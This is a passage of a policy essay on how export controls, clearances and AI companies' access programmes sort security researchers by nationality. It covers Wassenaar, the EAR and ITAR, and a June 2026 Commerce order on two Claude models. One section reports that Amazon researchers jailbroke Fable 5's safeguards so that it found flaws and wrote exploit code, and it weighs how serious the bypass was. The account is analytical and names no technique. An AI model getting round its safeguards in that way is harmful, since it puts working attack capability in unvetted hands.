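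Shared vetting is the least persuasive of these advantages because it applies only to people whom a government has vetted. Most Australians have never been vetted, so Australia's vetting system would not justify a company admitting all of them. The five governments also disagree on whether a foreigner can hold a Secret clearance.

Intelligence sharing could be more useful if the governments were willing to check names for a private company. But what they know about a person depends more on where she has lived than on her citizenship.

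Extradition is less certain than the argument requires, even between close allies. Gary McKinnon, a British citizen, admitted breaking into US military and NASA computers, but the home secretary blocked his extradition in 2012 on human rights grounds. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to extradite Lauri Love, who had British and Finnish citizenship, to face similar charges. Romania, which is not in Five Eyes, sent the hacker known as Guccifer to the United States in 2016. For a company worried about legal reach, a country's extradition record is a better guide than its membership of an intelligence partnership.

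The larger objection is that the Five Eyes leaves out roughly 94 per cent of the world's population. Only three of its members belong to NATO, so it excludes 29 NATO allies, including Germany, France and Estonia. It also excludes Japan and South Korea, which have defence treaties with the United States. The Air Force ran into part of this problem with its own contests and added Sweden to the eligible countries six years before Sweden joined NATO.

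Counting residence as well as citizenship, as New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries does, would fix some of the odder results. It would include an Indian researcher living in Leeds, whose history officials can check and who is subject to British courts, but it would not help an equally skilled colleague who has never left Bangalore.

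## How export controls sort researchers by nationality

Clearance rules depend mainly on whether a person is a citizen of the country whose secrets she would see, while American export controls treat foreigners differently depending on their nationality. A Canadian, an Indian and an Iranian who do the same job in a Texas office can face different restrictions on access to the same source code before anyone has looked into their conduct or contacts.

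### When a conversation is an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are BIS's rules for technology with commercial uses or both civil and military uses. Their deemed export rule covers source code and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read. An employer can therefore let a foreign engineer run a controlled program without a deemed export licence, but may need one before letting her read its source code.

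Boston College lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways a release can happen. An engineer who explains an unpublished design at a whiteboard may therefore be exporting it to the home country of each person in the room.

The rules do not cover published information or "fundamental research", whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A researcher can therefore post a full account of an attack technique without a licence, but her firm may need one before she explains the unpublished version to a foreign colleague in the same office.

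An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign researcher only if it would need one to send that technology to the researcher's home country. To find out, it has to classify the technology, work out which country the researcher counts as belonging to, look up the rules for that country and check for exceptions.

### Which country a person belongs to

The EAR classify a person by their latest citizenship or permanent residence, so the Indian researcher with British residence counts as British. She would still count as British if she became a British citizen and kept her Indian passport. When someone's status is unclear, for instance because of possible involvement with a foreign missile programme, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country they are more closely connected to.

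A person's employer can matter as much as their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign bodies that need special licences. A new American employer needs a licence to share technology with him only if that technology is controlled for India. If he is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, the American firm needs a licence to share any technology under the regulations, because BIS treats a release to him as a release to the organisation.

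The Commerce Department's own inspector general objected to the latest-status rule, arguing that it let people from sensitive countries see controlled technology without scrutiny if they had acquired citizenship or residence in a friendlier country. He wanted licences to depend on country of birth. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, Mondaq reports, and its *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) withdrew the proposed changes. The inspector general had a point, since a person's ties do not end when she gets a Canadian residence card. But birthplace is a worse guide to those ties, because a rule based on it treats someone who left Iran at the age of three like someone who left last year.

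The exemption for US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum covers only those who already hold that status, so an engineer waiting for an asylum decision is presumably still a foreign person. It is also unclear which country should determine the license requirement for a stateless person without permanent residence anywhere.

### A licence for one named person

If no exemption or exception applies, the firm files an application through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal. The firm must also send the foreign person's résumé, identity documents, and a separate letter of explanation, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2024).

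Microsoft's lawyer Cristin Flynn Goodwin told Congress that an average export licence application took six to ten hours to prepare and about 30 days of waiting, with complex cases taking 90 days or more (Goodwin, 2016, *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin*). These figures are ten years old, and Microsoft has experienced export staff, so a small security firm might well take longer. While it waits, the firm must keep the employee away from the controlled work. If she leaves, her replacement needs a separate application.

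Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, although China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. But a later exception lets many Chinese nationals in the United States see security tools.

### The stricter arms regulations

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military equipment and related technical data. BIS warns that offensive military exploits may also be "defense articles", in which case the ITAR take precedence over the EAR.

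Under the ITAR, Boston College's guide counts a person's past and present citizenships and her permanent residence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds her country of birth. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian is treated only as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR her employer has to consider Iran as well.

Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, to which the State Department's policy is to deny licences. An application for a national of one of these countries is unlikely to succeed, even if the person has a good record. Just Security suggests that AI companies may have to keep Chinese employees out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, though not away from models in general. Section 126.18 relaxes the nationality rules for some foreign companies by letting them screen employees for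 contacts with certain countries.

Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom get special treatment. Section 126.5 allows many unclassified exports to Canada without a licence, but only to people and firms that qualify under Canada's registration rules. Dual nationals can qualify unless their other country is on the barred list. Since September 2024, section 126.7 has allowed licence-free transfers among approved users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, except for a list of excluded technologies. New Zealand has no equivalent exemption, despite belonging to the Five Eyes.

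These exemptions mainly help defence suppliers and governments. An independent researcher with Indian citizenship does not become an approved user by living in Leeds, and her citizenship would still count if a British defence firm hired her.

### How a rule against spyware reached security researchers

Security researchers had little reason to study these rules before December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to control certain tools connected with "intrusion software". Britain apparently proposed the control. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, named commercial hacking software from Hacking Team, Gamma and Vupen as examples of what the Commerce Department understood the control to target. Campaigners had linked such products to spying on dissidents.

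The negotiators controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Wolf, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, explained that if the software were controlled, anyone with an infected computer could become an exporter by forwarding an email. A researcher who reports a serious flaw often has to explain how to develop an exploit for it, so the technology control covered much of what she would tell the people responsible for fixing the flaw.

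BIS set out how it would apply the agreement in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would look favourably on applications for American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, for commercial partners in a group of friendly countries and for the governments of the other four Five Eyes members. It would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit the kind of unpatched flaws that most vulnerability researchers look for.

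By the Federal Register's count, the proposal drew 264 comments. Wolf described them as almost entirely negative.

Google objected to the rule's effects on both its own staff and outside researchers. Martin and Willis (2015) wrote that the company might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug trackers and some in-person conversations. Google had by then paid more than $4 million in rewards to researchers from over 30 countries. It wanted a standing exception for anyone who reported a flaw to a manufacturer.

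*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (McGuire, 2016) reports that Symantec, which then made the Norton antivirus programs, expected to need about a thousand new licences, compared with fewer than a dozen a year at the time. Microsoft estimated that it would need hundreds or thousands. In Goodwin's example, a researcher in Switzerland sends Microsoft a suspected flaw. An American employee would probably need a licence to discuss it with him, and might need another to bring in a Polish colleague who works in Britain. If they confirmed the flaw, the programmers writing the patch might need licences too, depending on their nationalities. Microsoft handled more than a thousand such reports a year.

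*Testimony for the Record* (Mulholland, 2016) describes a real case at VMware, which makes software for data centres. A researcher in Poland, whose parent company was Dutch, found a flaw. VMware coordinated its response from the United States and Canada and wrote the patch in India, and several of its engineers in the United States were not US persons. Mulholland counted the licences this would have required: Poland to the Netherlands, Poland to the United States, the Netherlands to the United States, the United States to India, and several more for the engineers in American offices. He thought the researcher would probably have given up without reporting the flaw.

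All these figures are forecasts by companies that wanted the rule withdrawn, and nobody could test them because the rule never took effect. BIS had also said that it would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, though Google doubted that this was always true. Mulholland's prediction that outside reports would dry up is the hardest to accept. More than half of the outside reports VMware received in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries. The 2013 controls had taken effect in the European Union at the end of 2014, and European researchers evidently kept reporting flaws. Goodwin noted that other Wassenaar members seemed to license more permissively than the United States proposed to, which may explain why the reports continued.

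The companies were more persuasive about the definition. McGuire argued that testers need software that evades detection, defeats protections and extracts data, because real attackers' software does the same. Testers and attackers differ in intent and permission, so no list of technical features could separate them. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, also told BIS that the wording was too broad and vague. Even Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), which accepted that the controls were not meant to restrict exploit research, found that the proposal lacked clear protections for it.

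### The withdrawal from Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into fully updated phones, browsers and other products. The Zero Day Initiative, then owned by Hewlett-Packard (HP), bought the exploits and passed the details to manufacturers. Before the March 2015 contest in Vancouver, the organisers told entrants to ask their lawyers whether they needed export authorisation, as Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) reported.

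That autumn, HP pulled out of the mobile phone edition in Tokyo. It said licences were hard to get "in real time" during a contest, when a researcher shows an exploit and people from several countries have to examine it at once. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules (SC Media, *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*).

The episode is often exaggerated. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, had announced that the contest would continue without HP, but Goodwin told Congress that a security conference in Japan had been cancelled. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, Ruiu (2015) called HP's withdrawal the first real research casualty of the new wording and asked for help with prizes. Threatpost also reported that he was looking for a new sponsor.

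HP withdrew because of Japan's rules, not the American proposal. McGuire described Japan's version as having exceptions for nearly every conceivable security product, yet HP, one of the world's largest technology companies, could not be sure that a hacking contest was legal. Independent researchers could hardly have spent $1 million finding out. According to *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017), the Initiative, by then owned by the Japanese company Trend Micro, was back in Tokyo in November 2017 with a prize pool of more than $500,000. Wassenaar had not yet published its changes, so a company that judged the legal risk differently could evidently hold the contest under the old text.

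### Exemptions for people fixing flaws

The Obama administration decided to renegotiate the control after 125 members of Congress signed a letter of protest. Langevin (2016) welcomed the decision in the House of Representatives that February, in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*.

The talks produced three changes in December 2017. One reworded the control on tools to refer to "command and control", to focus it on software for running attacks. Another excluded products that only deliver basic updates. The third, and most important for researchers, removed technology from control when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or "cyber incident response", which means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack. Virus Bulletin welcomed this in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017),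 citing Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who had worked to improve the agreement.

The United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised text. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the controls and License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports). Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that exporters still need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. That starting point is the same as in 2015, but ACE now covers most destinations.

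The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sorts recipients by BIS's country groups:

- Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. ACE covers neither exports to these countries nor releases to their nationals in the United States.
- Groups D:1 and D:5 include China and Russia. ACE covers private recipients there only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if they belong to a favoured category such as banks, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies. These limits do not apply to deemed exports.
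- For governments, ACE excludes all five D groups, which also take in Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. Police and national incident response teams in those three places can receive certain items.

Besides ministries, the rule on "government end users" covers state research institutes, telephone companies in which the state owns at least 25 per cent, and individuals acting on a government's behalf. One commenter warned that companies would have to check bug bounty hunters for government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. In the Federal Register (2022), BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the rule because governments could otherwise use individuals to get the tools.

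BIS was right that an individual can act for a government, and this rule at least depends on what a person is doing, while a nationality rule covers everyone with the same passport. But an independent researcher may struggle to prove that she has no government client, and a company that can't tell may choose not to reply to her.

The 2022 revision listed examples of government end users and made minor edits to the text. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022) explain that BIS also barred exporters from using the separate exception for encryption products when they know the product will be used in an unauthorised attack. Otherwise an exporter could have avoided ACE's ban by adding encryption to an attack tool.

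The 2021 rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for its predecessor by BIS's later count. The shorter comment period may explain some of the drop, but the exemptions had probably met the main objections. Some commenters still found the definition of disclosure too narrow, because researchers also share techniques unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of this sharing was not controlled and promised guidance instead of changing the definition.

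### Sharing an exploit with an Iranian colleague

Suppose the researcher in Texas finds a flaw in one of her firm's products. She wants help from an Iranian engineer on the repair team, who is in the United States on a work visa. Whether she may share something with the engineer depends on its form and purpose.

A researcher can give the compiled exploit to a colleague who is one of the people responsible for the repair. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that an unpublished exploit in machine-readable form is not a controlled "cybersecurity item". Her unpublished notes on how to build it can be, but the disclosure exclusion exempts them here because of his role in the repair, whatever his nationality.

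Suppose he also needs the source code of the firm's private tool for delivering exploits and controlling compromised computers. The exclusion covers technology but not this kind of software, and ACE does not cover Iranian nationals, so the firm needs a licence to share it with him. It would not need one to show the same code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, as long as the colleague was not acting for a government.

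The table also includes an engineer at a private Chinese company in Shanghai that maintains an affected component. It assumes that nobody involved works for a government, is on a restricted list or is planning an unauthorised attack. Sanctions law could separately restrict dealings with the Iranian.

| What she shares | Iranian colleague in Texas | Chinese colleague in Texas | Engineer in Shanghai |
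|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled exploit | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished notes on building it, to repair the flaw | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The same notes, for a general training course | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Source code of the delivery tool, to repair the flaw | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| The same source code, for a general training course | Licence | No licence | Licence |

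Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If the Iranian had become a permanent resident of Canada, he would count as Canadian and the firm would not need a licence for any of this. If the engineer in Shanghai worked for the Texas firm's own subsidiary, ACE would also cover the training course. If she worked for a state-owned telephone company, she could receive the notes for the repair but not the tool.

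The results are more sensible than those of the 2015 proposal, which could have required a licence for each of these colleagues to see the notes. But the rules still treat the Iranian as a greater risk than a stranger in Shanghai who needs the same tool for the same repair, even though the Iranian works in Texas under his employer's supervision and nothing in the example suggests he is more of a risk.

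### Applying the same approach to AI tools

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that lawyers dispute whether letting a foreigner use an AI model over the internet is an export. Either way, a government or company that sorted users of AI security tools by nationality would face several of the problems from the Wassenaar dispute.

Definitions based on technique would be at least as hard to apply. A model often explains how an exploit works when it supplies one, so a single answer could contain both an uncontrolled program and controlled know-how. Nobody can classify the answer before the model has written it. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Logs would help a company find a violation but would not prevent the first one.

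Licences for named people would scale badly. If a trusted access programme had 10,000 foreign users and each needed a licence, Goodwin's estimate of six to ten hours per licence implies 60,000 to 100,000 hours of preparation, or roughly 30 to 50 people working for a year. A standard form for AI users could cut that figure considerably, but the wait for a licence would be harder to shorten. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, in April 2014, Symantec saw a surge of attacks within four hours. A defender who needed a new licence would have had to wait about a month.

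Exemptions for defenders solved much of the problem for bug reports, so they are the part of this history most worth copying. But they came late. The United States finished revising its rule more than eight years after the original agreement. They also fit AI tools imperfectly, because the disclosure exclusion covers people who are reporting a flaw or working with those who can repair it. The researcher with the suspicious image file wants a model's help earlier, while she is still finding out whether there is a flaw. An exemption for AI tools would have to cover that search as well, when no maintainer can yet vouch for her work.

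## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Its order barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's Claude models. At first the order had no exemption for people fixing security flaws. Wassenaar negotiators had taken four years to add such an exemption to their own rules.

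### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to some members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive security work. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos models through Glasswing in early June.

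At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to the two models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for every customer that evening.

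Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. (Mayer Brown puts the gap at one week, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.) The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for a small group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The public still had no access to either model.

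On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers around the world could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

### How serious was the bypass?

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

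David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the government's response. In his account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls because the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick's first letter gave another reason, which was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

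The worry was reasonable, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak had removed all of Fable's safeguards, anyone with an ordinary account might have had that ability. The two sides disagreed about how much of it the Amazon researchers had accessed.

On 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and said that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow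 jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that weaker models on the market could reproduce the results.

Outsiders cannot fully check either account. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the first letter before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and not, as one congresswoman suggested, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers approved of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate. But only Anthropic has reported this finding, and CAISI may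 have reached it after the order.

Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already feuding with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A grudge against Anthropic became a less convincing explanation on 26 June, when its rival OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners.

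The terms on which the order ended also help explain it, because none of them concerns anyone's nationality. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to DW, the company promised the department that it would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

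The original problem had little to do with nationality either, since an American could have used the same jailbreak. Officials probably wrote a rule about foreigners because export law lets them act on foreign access within a day. They had no comparable power over Americans' access. Ten days earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on advanced models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for their release.

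### The security experts' letter

Within two days of the shutdown, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, was leading a protest by security professionals. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by that Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media soon counted more than 100. The signers included Katie Moussouris, who had worked to improve the Wassenaar rules, and the chief executive of Sophos, a security company.

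They argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and that no model can write secure code without the ability in question. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI, but they wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluation, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and go no further than public safety requires.

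Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept for a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. The first letter had treated the two models alike.

A security blogger agreed in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse* that the models were nothing special, but accused many of the signers of having argued the opposite for money nine weeks earlier. If the accusation is fair, those signers are less credible on how dangerous the models are. Several signers also run security companies and had a commercial interest in getting the models back. Their claim about other models is stronger because anyone with access to those models can test it.

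The open letter objected to defenders losing access to the models, and American defenders had lost it too. The letter did not argue against sorting people by nationality. It is hard to say how many people would have signed if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign nationals.

### Is using Claude an export?

The first letter cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

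The second power matches the government's stated fear but is much narrower than the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis, given reports about the models, but knows of no precedent for using a country-specific provision to require a licence for every foreigner. The order required a licence for a Canadian accountant with a Claude subscription as well as for a Russian intelligence officer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which uses by military intelligence concerned the government.

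Both powers also require an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, that means a "release" of technology or source code. Claude users send questions and receive answers, but they never see the source code or the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies throughout the cloud industry rely on them.

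The government could reply in at least two ways. It could argue that access to a model gives away the technology itself because of "distillation", in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rule leaves out compiled object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

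Rozenshtein and Just Security argue more convincingly that some answers, such as instructions for developing attack tools, may themselves be controlled technology. Users do receive those answers. But the letter named the two models and required a licence for all access to them, even to summarise a novel. Many answers about security would not be controlled either, because the rules exempt compiled exploits and technology that people exchange to disclose or repair a flaw.

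The weights are the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The second letter exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, so they presumably still needed a licence for the model that had caused the dispute.

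On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he too doubted that remote use was an export. Judging by the letter's text, the objections look stronger than the government's case.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the missing power to control foreigners' remote use of items that already fall under export law. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach remote access. Its supporters say much the same. FDD Action endorsed it on 25 June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as a way to close a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use advanced American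 chips over the internet. In August the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Even if the bill becomes law, officials who want to restrict access to a model will still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company's products draft and manage legal cases. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. The company had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control covered access to an AI model in the cloud. It also cited the legal protection for "informational materials", which stops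 the government from using certain sanctions powers against books, films and similar works.

A week later the government withdrew the restriction that Legion wanted a judge to strike down. The court may therefore never rule in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* on whether remote use of a model is an export, although the company could argue that the department still has the power to reimpose the restriction.

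### Screening people or approving employers

To obey the order without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know which of its users were US persons. A payment card or an internet address can suggest where a customer is, but not her citizenship. Checking for American passports would have excluded permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Business accounts are even harder to check, because a company may share one account among thousands of employees or build Claude into a product whose users never deal with Anthropic.

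Anthropic could have quickly added a tick-box declaration, but any foreign intelligence officer could have ticked the box. With several months, it could perhaps have collected documents from everyone who wanted these two models. It would then have held copies of passports and residence cards for a large share of its customers, who by its own count number in the hundreds of millions, and criminals would have had a strong reason to steal those copies. The order failed partly because it gave too little notice, but more time would not have made the check cheap or safe.

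The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by asking a different question. The government approved an organisation, and the organisation's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 along with everyone else there. This is far easier to run, because an employer knows who its staff are, can watch what they do and can dismiss them. It also changed who had access, sometimes in surprising ways:

| | Did the 12 June order bar her? | Fable 5, 12–30 June | Mythos 5, 26–30 June |
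|---|---|---|---|
| American working alone | No | No access | No access |
| Indian citizen with a green card, working alone | No | No access | No access |
| Indian engineer on a work visa at an approved organisation | Yes | No access | Access, once Anthropic had restored it |
| Indian engineer on a work visa at another US firm | Yes | No access | No access |
| British researcher working alone in Leeds | Yes | No access | No access |

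For the last four days of the controls, the only person in the table with access to either model was someone the original order had barred. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to independent researchers, but they had lost access to Fable 5, and an exemption for approved employers could not help them because they had no employer.

An organisation's nationality still mattered, because the approved partners were all American. An Indian engineer at an electricity company in Ohio might have access while another doing the same job at a German company did not. On 30 June, the day the legal restriction ended, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" and was still working with the government to add others, including international members of Glasswing.

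### Choosing "trusted partners" after June

The June executive order uses the same phrase, "trusted partners", for those who get early access to powerful models. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of their computer security abilities.

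The order sets no citizenship or nationality requirement for partners. Its only guidance is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate passage on wider access to security tools lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The order does not mention independent researchers. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that officials leave out could not sue under it.

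The rest of the answer is probably in the framework, which the government finished in early August and decided to keep private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish who the partners were or whether foreign governments could qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that companies in the process agreed to the arrangement, but the public and most of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that the companies had trouble finding out how to join. A foreign security firm might therefore be eligible but have no way to find out.

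There is some reason to keep the classified test secret, since an adversary could use a published threshold to work out which models are worth stealing. There seems to be less reason to keep the criteria for applying from a hospital or a foreign security firm. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical limits, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

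He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order, which made the voluntary framework sound less voluntary. BIS could issue another "is informed" letter very quickly because it does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

By September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The reason given was that the developers were American companies. Britain is a close US ally and belongs to the Five Eyes, and the institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, but the request took no account of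 the testers' record.

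## How AI companies' cyber access programmes use country, documents and ownership

Most people who want an AI model's help with security work apply to the company that runs the model rather than applying for an export licence or a clearance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a stated citizenship rule, but an applicant's country can affect the result through where she opens her account, which government issued her identity document and who owns her employer. US officials also take part in the review for Anthropic's highest tier.

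### What each tier allows

Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak has had two since August.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
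| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations; a few individuals have access as exceptions | None stated |

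All three Anthropic tiers include the same models but differ in what the safeguards allow. Individuals with Defense Access can now use Claude Mythos models, which Anthropic previously limited to organisations. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models members can use. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0 per cent. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for Blue members, so a researcher who needs to build exploits gains almost nothing from Blue membership. The test contains only high-risk requests, however, and therefore understates how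 much Blue helps with everyday defence.

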